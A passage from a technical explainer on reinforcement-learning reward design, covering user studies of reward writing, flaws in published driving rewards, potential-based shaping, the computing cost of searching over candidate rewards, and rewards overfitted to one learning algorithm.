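| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This is a plausible ranking, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation for a 4 × 4 grid with food and water nine steps apart shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on nearly every step. If it leaves and reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way and about 8.7 while it eats, until thirst returns after ten steps on average. It then loses 9 on the walk back, so it averages less than 0.1 per step over the whole trip. On about 60% of trips, the agent gets thirsty before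 it reaches the food.

The best policy here depends on how many steps the agent spends in each state, which a ranking of states leaves out. The positive sign of the 0.3 is not the cause. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four rewards does not change the best policy. The reward is then 0 at the water, 0.7 for each step of eating, and -1.3 for each step of walking back thirsty.

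Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. One of them, P23, noted that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would stay at the water collecting rewards instead of looking for food. Yet P23 evidently didn't work out the sums for their own reward function, which gave 0.5 for that state and 1 for the best one, and which failed in the layout with food and water far apart.

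Booth and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they didn't pay attention to how rewards accumulate. The study covered a single toy problem, and participants had only an hour. But writing a reward was easier here than in most real tasks, because participants knew the task metric and had to choose only four numbers.

Many participants also discarded rewards that were better than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with all of each participant's rewards, using standard versions of three algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, summed over all training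 episodes, and submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call such submitted rewards overfitted. This test is easy to fail, because one clear loss is enough and a participant with three discarded rewards faces nine comparisons across the three algorithms.

### Non-experts with goals or rewards

If ranking states is the natural way to write a reward, people without training might do better by stating a goal instead. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with three simple tasks: a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and must keep its battery charged. Fifteen people watched videos of the desired behaviour. For each video, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end and separately filled in a table of points for taking an action while a given fact was true.

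Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot puts it down at the end. Rani and colleagues then ran a version with five participants in which the videos showed when each fact stopped being true. The share of correct answers rose to 73% for goals and 67% for rewards. In another version, which gave points only for facts and not for actions, both shares were 67%.

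Participants still preferred goals, and 87% found them easier to specify. Writing a reward took them nearly twice as long as writing a goal, and they rated it as more work. A separate group of 15 people picked the video that matched a given goal or reward, and they were right more than 90% of the time with both.

Rani and colleagues point out that agents in these tasks could not get stuck in loops, so this result contradicts the Hungry Thirsty study less than it seems to. In the main study, more than a third of the rewards were correct but had more non-zero entries than necessary. Points for intermediate steps do little harm if the agent can collect them only once on its way to the end. The study therefore shows that people can fill in a table of rewards about as well as they can state a goal, but it doesn't test whether they can foresee what happens when an agent can collect the same reward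 repeatedly.

### Checking published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They devised eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without training an agent:

- Does it reward ways of driving, such as staying in lane, as well as outcomes?
- Does it rank pairs of trajectories as people would?
- How much risk does it accept?
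- Does undesirable behaviour in a trained agent raise its return?
- Does it leave out something that matters?
- Does it count the same thing twice?
- Did the designer tune it by trial and error?
- Does the paper give the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode?

The fourth check requires a trained agent. Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning. The last check matters because a bonus of 0.5 can be harmless at γ = 0.8 and ruinous at γ = 0.9, so nobody can judge a reward function without details such as γ. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described all these details thoroughly.

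Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other cars or steering straight. Each of these can be bad driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied most closely. None of these eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself, or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

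Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Anyone would prefer the second. They could calculate both undiscounted returns for nine papers. In seven, the crash had the higher return because the rewards for progress before it added up to more than the penalty.

The check for risk also catches rewards that rank these two correctly. It adds a third trajectory, a successful drive, and looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

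G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 1 per kilometre and −50 for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. Staying parked has a return of 0, a successful drive has a return of 10, and a crash halfway has a return of 5 − 50 = −45. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of completing the trip is about 0.82, or 4.5 successful trips for every crash. Including the 5 km driven before the crash, this is 50 km per crash. Any policy that drives further than this between crashes has a higher expected return than staying parked.

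At 1 point per kilometre, a crash penalty of 50 cancels the reward for 50 km of driving, so the total is positive whenever the car averages more than 50 km between crashes. The penalty always equals this break-even distance in kilometres. To raise the distance to a million kilometres, the designer would have to set the penalty to a million. A penalty of 50 has little effect on the total because the car earns 1 point every kilometre and loses the 50 only when it crashes.

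Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where nobody gets hurt, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

One objection is that a realistic penalty for crashing would stop the agent from learning to drive, because it crashes constantly early in training and would soon learn that standing still is better. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value, so that the final reward function still reflects how much risk is acceptable.

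### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proposed giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding to the reward of each step from s to s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

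[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except the two ends, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The sum is the same in a task that never ends, provided the potentials are bounded, because γ^T shrinks to zero. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

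At the fork, let the tile have a potential of 0.5 and every other state 0, with γ = 0.9. On the long route the terms are:

| Step | Shaping term | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| fork to first stop | 0 | 0 |
| first stop to tile | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 |
| tile to third stop | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.81 × (−0.5) = −0.405 |
| third stop to end | 0 | 0 |

The agent still gets a positive reward the first time it reaches the tile, but it loses all of it when it leaves, so the long route is worth 2.916, as it was without shaping. If the agent stays on the tile, it receives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 on every step, and these rewards also add up to −0.405 when discounted back to the fork. On the tile, staying forever is now worth −0.5 and going on is worth 3.1. Without shaping they were worth 0 and 3.6, so both have dropped by the tile's potential of 0.5 and the gap between them is the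 same.

This holds for every state and action. Klassen's slides prove it by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q*, the Q-values of the best policy:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Subtracting Φ shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

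*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the claim that a loop earns nothing under potential-based shaping. Single steps of a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and so can standing still if the potential is negative. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with potential −1 receives 0.01 on every step. Over an infinite future, these rewards have a discounted sum of 1. Any other policy starting from the same state would collect the same total from shaping, so an agent cannot use loops to increase its return from shaping.

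The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, or the cancellation is incomplete. If the designer gave the end of the short route a potential of 3, that route would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, more than the long one.

The same condition explains why adding a constant to every step can change which route is better. Müller and Kudenko note that adding c to every step is like giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). With a true potential, however, the last step would have to add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. For a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.9, the last step's penalty would be 10, which is the discounted sum of its usual penalty and all the later ones that the agent escapes by finishing. The short route then totals −9 and the long one about −7.1, so the long route is again better by 1.916.

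Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of additive term for transitions between states is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or its original rewards. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to show it.

The potential does not have to be accurate, because a bad guess can slow learning but doesn't change how the policies rank. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses a model that interprets images to produce the potentials.

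The ideal potential is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential and γ = 0.9, the shaped reward for the next step at the fork is 0.9 × 3.24 − 2.916 = 0 on the long route and 1 − 2.916 = −1.916 on the short one, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would choose correctly. The expected shaped reward is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse one. The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study were trying to write this kind of reward, in which each step's reward reflects how good the step is. But they would have had to know V* in advance to write it correctly, as with Pitis's reward for a fixed γ.

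### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but an algorithm may still fail to find that policy. Wiewiora (2011) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on certain algorithms as starting them with Q-values equal to the potentials. How much shaping helps therefore depends on the initial Q-values as well as the potentials. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential, V*, in a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its initial Q-values were 0, but when they were 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

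Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared several forms of shaping in two small navigation tasks. The agent sees only the cells near it and has to find the one gap in a wall or in a line of lava. It gets a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. They trained the agent with PPO, using ten seeds for each combination of reward, task and field of view.

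One of the rewards had the same flaw as the 1998 bicycle reward: it rewarded agents for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal but didn't penalize them for increasing it. Moving back and forth between two cells earned about 2, more than reaching the goal. The agents didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus. When the bonus used the same distance in potential-based form, agents with the same 7 × 7 view reached the goal 97% of the time in the wall task and 61% in the lava task.

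This was no better than using no shaping, when they succeeded 100% and 76% of the time. A straight line to the goal often runs into the wall or the lava. A potential based on the shortest path through the gap raised success in the lava task to 93%, but the designer needs a map of the maze to calculate that path.

Shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to −1 at the start and let it rise to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the episode, so its potential must be 0 too, and stepping into it immediately raises the potential to 0. This gives no advantage over a whole episode, because an agent that dies and one that succeeds collect the same total from shaping. But early in training, an agent hasn't yet learned what it loses by dying. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended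 in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

Even the shortest-path potential sometimes hurt learning. When the agent could see only a 5 × 5 area, three of ten runs with shaping in the wall task got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small positive terms for standing still caused the loops, but reversing the sign of those terms didn't solve the problem, and the cause remained unknown.

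Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If a driving reward gives 1 per kilometre and takes away 50 for a crash, crashing once every 50 km scores the same as not driving, with or without the shaping.

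## Why each candidate reward needs a full training run, and what that costs

A designer can settle some questions about a reward function on paper, such as whether shaping changes the best policy or how many crashes are acceptable under a driving reward. Predicting how well the trained policy will do the task is harder, so designers usually train the policy and test it.

### A search inside a search

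Let A(R) be the policy that the learning algorithm A produces when it trains under the reward function R, and let F be the task metric. The designer wants

R* = argmax F(A(R))

where "argmax" picks out the candidate reward with the highest score. As in the similar formula from *RDA*, one search contains another, so every candidate the designer tries requires the algorithm to do its whole search for a policy again.

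The idea goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* what rewards evolution would build into an animal. Their F, which they call fitness, scores the agent's whole history of learning, so a reward that makes the agent learn faster scores higher even if the final policy is the same. Later versions, such as the one in *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), score only the trained policy.

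Singh and colleagues used a 6 × 6 version of Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld in which the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger in a lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, simulating several lifetimes for each, and repeated this with different learning and exploration rates. The best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
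| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

Few people would have written this table by hand, since it gives a higher reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states acts as a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked at this penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than none. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more often, but the agent ate less.

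A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the fitness measure exactly, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that it led to too little exploration. Their agents started with Q-values close to zero. If hungry steps give a small negative reward, the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries something new. A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't have this effect because it is never negative.

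*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) summarises two general results about this search. If the candidate rewards include the designer's own objective, the best candidate does at least as well as that objective. If the agent has no limitations, the best candidate does no better. The designer therefore has a reason to look for a different reward only because real algorithms explore badly, run out of time or get stuck. An algorithm that always found the best policy could train directly on the task metric, if a reward function can express it.

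These results don't include the computing time needed to find the better reward. To account for it, Bratman and colleagues gave agents a fixed amount of computing time per decision. Agents that used some of it to improve their own reward did better than agents that used all of it for planning, both in small grid tasks and in the board game Othello. But these agents were planners and could switch to a new reward between decisions. An agent that has to learn a new policy for each reward needs much more computing time for the same search.

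### Why the code doesn't reveal the score

A reward function's code gives the reward for each step, but the best policy also depends on how often the agent can reach each step, including steps no agent has taken yet.

Suppose the designer at the fork has records of an agent trained without the tile bonus, at γ = 0.9, that always took the long route and never stood still. Because J is linear in the reward, the designer can rescore these records with a bonus of 0.5, which raises the return from 2.916 to 3.37. Rescoring gives only the old policy's return under the new reward, so it doesn't reveal that an agent could earn 4.5 by staying on the tile. Training with the bonus could find that policy even though it never appears in the records.

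The score can also change suddenly. Let F be the share of episodes in which the agent wins the prize, let b be the bonus, and assume that training always finds the best policy. Then

| Bonus b | What the agent does | F(A(R)) |
|---|---|---|
| below −2.13 | takes the short route | 0 |
| −2.13 to 0.36 | takes the long route and finishes | 0.8 |
| above 0.36 | stays on the tile | 0 |

A designer who tries bonuses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets an 80% success rate each time, with no sign that 0.4 will reduce it to zero. The slope of F is zero everywhere except at the two jumps, where it is undefined, so the designer can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower b.

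These jumps are less sharp in real training, because policies act partly at random and runs stop before they reach the best policy. But computing the gradient of F with respect to the reward would still require differentiating through the whole training run. According to Bratman and colleagues, this is feasible only if the procedure that turns the agent's experience into a policy is differentiable. They were able to use approximate gradients for two types of planner. Some methods for learning agents differentiate through the agent's updates, but this requires access to the learning algorithm's internals, and most designers treat the algorithm as a black box.

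Li and colleagues explain why standard methods for black-box problems don't help much either when the reward is a program. Methods that estimate a slope by changing numbers slightly can adjust a program's constants but can't add a missing term. Evolution strategies search a continuous space, but programs are discrete. Another approach fits a fast statistical model to predict the score, but the data for that model would have to come from many full training runs.

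An experiment with small language models shows how misleading a formula can be. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trained models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, using reward formulas that another model had written. In each formula, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ are average scores for its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. Two formulas from the first round were:

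| Reward formula | Validation tasks completed |
|---|---|
| g₁ × (g₂ + (g₃ − 1) × g₄) | 2.3% |
| g₁ × (g₂ + 2g₃/3) + g₄ − 4(g₂ − 1) − 2 | 89.5% |

The formula with the best score of the eight in its round subtracts up to 4 points for good steps early on. The formula that scored 2.3% looks more sensible, because it gives no reward unless the agent completes the task.

A likely explanation is that the two formulas reward success differently when the step scores are the same. Under the formula that scored 89.5%, success adds g₂ + 2g₃/3, which is never negative. Under the other, it adds g₂ − (1 − g₃)g₄, which is negative when the early and middle steps score badly and the last ones score well, so an agent in that position gets more reward by failing. How much this matters depends on how often the agent is in that position during training, which can't be worked out from the formula.

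Reading the code does catch some failures. Another formula in the same round could never give a positive reward, and the model trained on it completed no tasks. But many bad rewards have no such obvious fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods, describes a task in which a simulated robot has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions for it, and all of them passed the checks before training. After a million steps of training with each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.

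### One run is a noisy measurement

Even a full training run gives the designer only one sample of the policies a reward can produce. A different random seed changes the network's starting weights and the agent's early experience, which can change the final policy.

The ALFWorld search produced the same formula three times in one round, with scores of 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%. Another formula scored 85.9% in an early round and 89.8% two rounds later. The eight scores in that later round ranged from 82.4% to 89.8%, so luck could account for much of the ranking. Cheng and colleagues similarly conclude that a single score is better for separating failing rewards from working ones than for ranking the working ones.

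A finer ranking would take several training runs per reward. Suppose, as a rough example, that scores from repeated runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With N runs of each of two rewards, the difference between their average scores has a typical error of 2√(2/N) points, so reducing the error to 1 point takes eight runs of each reward. The problem gets worse with more candidates, because the highest score is likely to be high partly by chance. If eight equally good rewards were each run once, the best score would on average be almost 3 points too high.

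Seeds can also determine whether an agent learns at all. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's maze, the agent got stuck in loops in three of ten runs that used an identical shaped reward. A designer who trained only once would have had a 30% chance of rejecting a reward that usually works, and a 70% chance of missing that it sometimes fails.

In their large experiments on Hungry Thirsty, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents for each reward. They then took the rewards whose scores differed most between two settings of the learning algorithm and trained agents on them 1,000 more times per setting, to check that the differences weren't due to chance. This was practical because each run took very little computation.

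### How common trial and error is

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 people from two large companies and two American universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error to refine their most recent one. Half had been working on robots. The sample was small and not random, but Knox and colleagues found a similar pattern in the driving papers they reviewed. They learned through correspondence how the reward functions in eight of the papers were designed, and all eight were designed by trial and error. The designers started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the trained car drove acceptably.

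*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes this as a loop in which the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy, evaluates its behaviour and revises the reward. It mentions a joking name for the process, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

Most people in the survey evaluated rewards by looking at the results of training. Eighteen watched the agent after training, 12 watched it during training, and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories, which a designer can do without training an agent.

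Watching the agent can reveal problems that don't show up in its score. In one test from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy from an automated search scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg.

When a run goes badly, the designer also has to guess why, and testing each guess takes another training run. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can describe the task correctly and still fail, because current algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. In the survey, 13 people had changed the reward when an agent's performance levelled off too low, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings, with some doing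 both. Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole.

### Counting the candidates

The reward function in Hungry Thirsty has four numbers. If each can take nine values, such as 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible rewards. Booth and colleagues report that 5,196 remained after they removed some that clearly didn't express the task. Training ten agents with each of these took 51,960 runs, and they repeated the experiment with other discount factors and learning rates.

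The 51,960 runs were feasible because their agent used Q-learning with a table of values, on a grid with 36 cells. With neural networks, each run took 3 to 11 minutes, so the same number of runs would have taken 108 to 397 days one after another. They therefore tested only 107 rewards with the three neural-network algorithms. Ten runs of each reward with each algorithm would still take about two weeks in sequence, at the average times they measured on their machine.

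Each extra weight in the reward multiplies the number of combinations by nine. A reward with eight weights, which is not many for a robot, has 9⁸, or about 43 million, combinations. Running each combination once, at 3 minutes per run, would take 245 years.

Nobody searches like this in practice. Tuning the eight weights one at a time would take only 72 runs, but the best value for one weight often depends on the others.

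Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the problem grows. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three further requirements: keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They added a penalty for breaking each requirement and tried seven weights per penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Each agent trained for 3 million steps.

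| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | all met the requirement, and many also reached the goal well |
| marker, lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and reached the goal well |
| marker, lava, energy | 343 | none met all three and reached the goal well |

The agent ignores a requirement if its weight is too low and neglects the goal if the weight is too high. With three requirements, the search used about a billion steps of simulated experience and found no usable combination of weights. The grid may have been too coarse to include a good combination, or an unlucky seed may have hidden one, since each combination got only one run. Using a finer grid or more seeds would require more runs.

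### What one run costs

The most resource-intensive runs discussed here are for GT Sophy, an agent that races at a superhuman level in the video game Gran Turismo. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a production version takes about ten days on an A100 (a data-centre graphics processor) and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. With one such set of machines, trying nine values for a single reward weight would take about three months, and trying every combination of nine values for each of two weights more than two years.

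Ma and colleagues automated the search with a language model and cut each candidate's training from about 1,500 epochs (fixed blocks of training) to 300. If time falls in proportion, each shortened run takes about two days. They acknowledge that these agents have probably not finished learning, although their behaviour is usually enough to compare them. The designer therefore chooses the reward that looks best after a fifth of the training, which might not be the best at the end. Ma and colleagues trained the final choice for the full length three times, each with a different random seed.

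Li and colleagues write that in robotics and in systems such as power grids, evaluating one reward takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. They measure the length of a search by the number of rewards it tries, because training takes far more time than any other step. One search they logged, for a pair of simulated robot hands closing a door, tried 128 rewards. At two hours each, evaluating them one after another would take more than ten days.

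The same problem arises with language models. The searches by Cheng and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and trained eight of them per round. Their figures imply the following costs, in arithmetic operations:

| Task | Runs in the search | Operations per run | Operations for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics problems | 64 | about 1 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6–7.2 × 10²⁰ |
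| ALFWorld | 128 | 0.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| ScienceWorld (simple science experiments in text) | 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |

On ALFWorld, the 128 search runs took 40 epochs each, or 5,120 in total, while the final model trained for 100. Nearly all the training therefore went into choosing the reward.

How long a run takes can also depend on the reward. With some rewards, the models learned to write longer answers to the mathematics problems, which slowed training. Cheng and colleagues therefore stopped each of these runs after at most 3.5 hours and scored the model as it was at that point. This puts a reward that slows training at a disadvantage, even if it would have produced a better model in the end.

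The gain from these extra training runs varies a lot between tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reward from the 64-run search raised accuracy to 60.5%, compared with 59.1% for a reward that only checks whether the answer is right. On the household tasks least like those in training, the search improved results from 29.7% to 65.0%. A simple reward for correct answers already works well in mathematics, so the search had less to improve there.

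### When the cost is small

For a very small task with known transition probabilities, a designer can find the best policy without any training. The 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty has 64 states (16 positions, hungry or not, thirsty or not), and a computer can solve the Bellman equations for all of them almost immediately. Booth and colleagues did this to check whether participants' rewards expressed the task. But solving the equations gives the best policy under R, which may not be the policy A(R) that an algorithm learns. For example, participant P20's final reward passed this check in the easiest layout, but agents trained on it with DDQN did very badly.

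A fast simulator also helps. A million steps take almost three hours at 100 steps per second but only ten seconds at 100,000, plus the time needed to update the network. Simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once can reach such speeds. When runs take minutes, a designer can test dozens of rewards in a day, with several seeds for each. A fast simulator isn't always available. GT Sophy, for example, learns from a commercial game running on consoles, so gathering experience faster takes more consoles.

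Testing several rewards in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Cheng and colleagues trained all eight models in a round in parallel, so a round took about as long as its slowest run. With a limit of 3.5 hours per run, the eight rounds of the mathematics search took at most 28 hours, instead of up to 224 if the models had been trained one at a time. But the rounds have to run in sequence, because the designer, or the program that proposes rewards, uses each round's results to decide what to try next. If each run takes ten days, five rounds take fifty days, however many machines are available.

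## Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A designer who picks a reward by its results has tested it with one learning algorithm, one set of hyperparameters (settings such as γ and the learning rate) and usually one environment. If any of these changes, the reward may no longer be the best, or may not work at all, and the designer has to repeat the search.

### What it means to overfit a reward

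Booth and colleagues call an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment together a learning context. Write F(R, D) for the task metric, averaged over policies trained with reward R in the contexts in D. A reward R₁ is overfit to a few contexts D₁, taken from a wider range D, if there is another reward R₂ such that

F(R₁, D₁) > F(R₂, D₁) but F(R₁, D) < F(R₂, D)

R₁ therefore does better than the other reward where the designer tested it, but worse on average elsewhere. The definition comes from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it beats another model on the training data but does worse on data in general. Here the reward takes the place of the model, the contexts in which the designer tried it are the training set, and the other contexts are the test set.

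The fork gives a small example. Let R₁ include the bonus of 0.5 for every step that ends on the tile, and let R₂ have no bonus. If training always finds the best policy, the agent wins the prize in the following share of episodes:

| γ | With the bonus (R₁) | Without it (R₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.8 |
| average | 0.27 | 0.53 |

At γ = 0.6 the bonus makes the long route worth taking, but at the higher values the agent never leaves the tile. A designer who tested only at γ = 0.6 would choose R₁, which is overfit to that setting. This does no harm if nobody uses another γ, so whether a reward counts as overfit depends on the range D one has in mind.

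### The same rewards under different settings

To find out how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on the Hungry Thirsty gridworld with their 5,196 candidate rewards, using ten agents for each reward and setting. They compared discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. The score was the total number of steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes of 200 steps each.

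They then ranked the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order under two settings, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
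| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, whichever of two randomly chosen rewards did better at γ = 0.99 also did better at γ = 0.8 about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking thousands of rewards at one discount factor therefore gives almost no information about how a typical pair will compare at the other.

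One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. In 1,000 further runs per setting, it scored about 94,000 on average at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99. The reward describes the task well enough at γ = 0.99, so the low score probably came from the learning. A rough calculation supports this if the Q-values start near zero. An agent that gets −1 on nearly every step has a return of about −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. With a learning rate of 0.05, estimates take on the order of 1/(0.05 × (1 − γ)) updates to settle, which is 100 at γ = 0.8 and 2,000 at γ = 0.99. The grid has 864 combinations of state and action, so in 400,000 steps each gets fewer than 500 updates on average. At γ = 0.99, actions the agent has seldom tried would therefore have higher estimated values than familiar ones for most of the training.

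Another reward failed at γ = 0.5 for a different reason. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.1 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. It scored about 99,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, staying hungry and thirsty forever is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. Drinking, then walking to the food and eating, is worth at most −0.13, because food and water are at least five steps apart on this grid, so the best policy is never to drink. Changing γ changes the objective as well as the learning, so some of the disagreement between the rankings comes from rewards that no longer express the task. The learning rate has no effect on which policy is best, so this doesn't explain the correlation of 0.11 between learning rates.

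### Four algorithms

For the smaller comparison between algorithms, Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that participants in their user study had written and that were valid in the easiest layouts. For each reward, they trained ten agents for 5,000 episodes with each of four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN, PPO and A2C. Like PPO, A2C trains a policy together with a critic.

| Algorithms compared | Rank correlation |
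|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

With only 107 rewards, a true correlation of zero would typically be measured as about 0.07 above or below zero by chance, so only the correlation between PPO and A2C is clearly different from zero. Even these two algorithms order only about five in eight pairs of rewards the same way.

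PPO and A2C also had the same best reward, the task metric itself, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. That reward had done very poorly with Singh and colleagues' agents on a version of the task without episodes.

The reward with the largest gap between DDQN and A2C gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. In the first ten runs it scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, which means the A2C agents hardly ever ate. An agent that keeps drinking at the water earns 0.2 on most steps, so the A2C agents may have learned to do that, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

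### How much of the disagreement is noise

Booth and colleagues used that reward to train 30 more agents with each algorithm. The average for DDQN fell to about 139,000 and the average for A2C rose to about 15,000. The gap was still large and statistically significant, but it had shrunk by almost half. Some shrinkage is expected when researchers remeasure the most extreme of many noisy results.

Noise also lowers rank correlations. If many rewards are about equally good, their order after ten runs each will be partly random, and another ten runs each under the same settings would give a different order. Booth and colleagues didn't report how well two rankings made under the same settings agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.07 and 1 comes from the change in γ.

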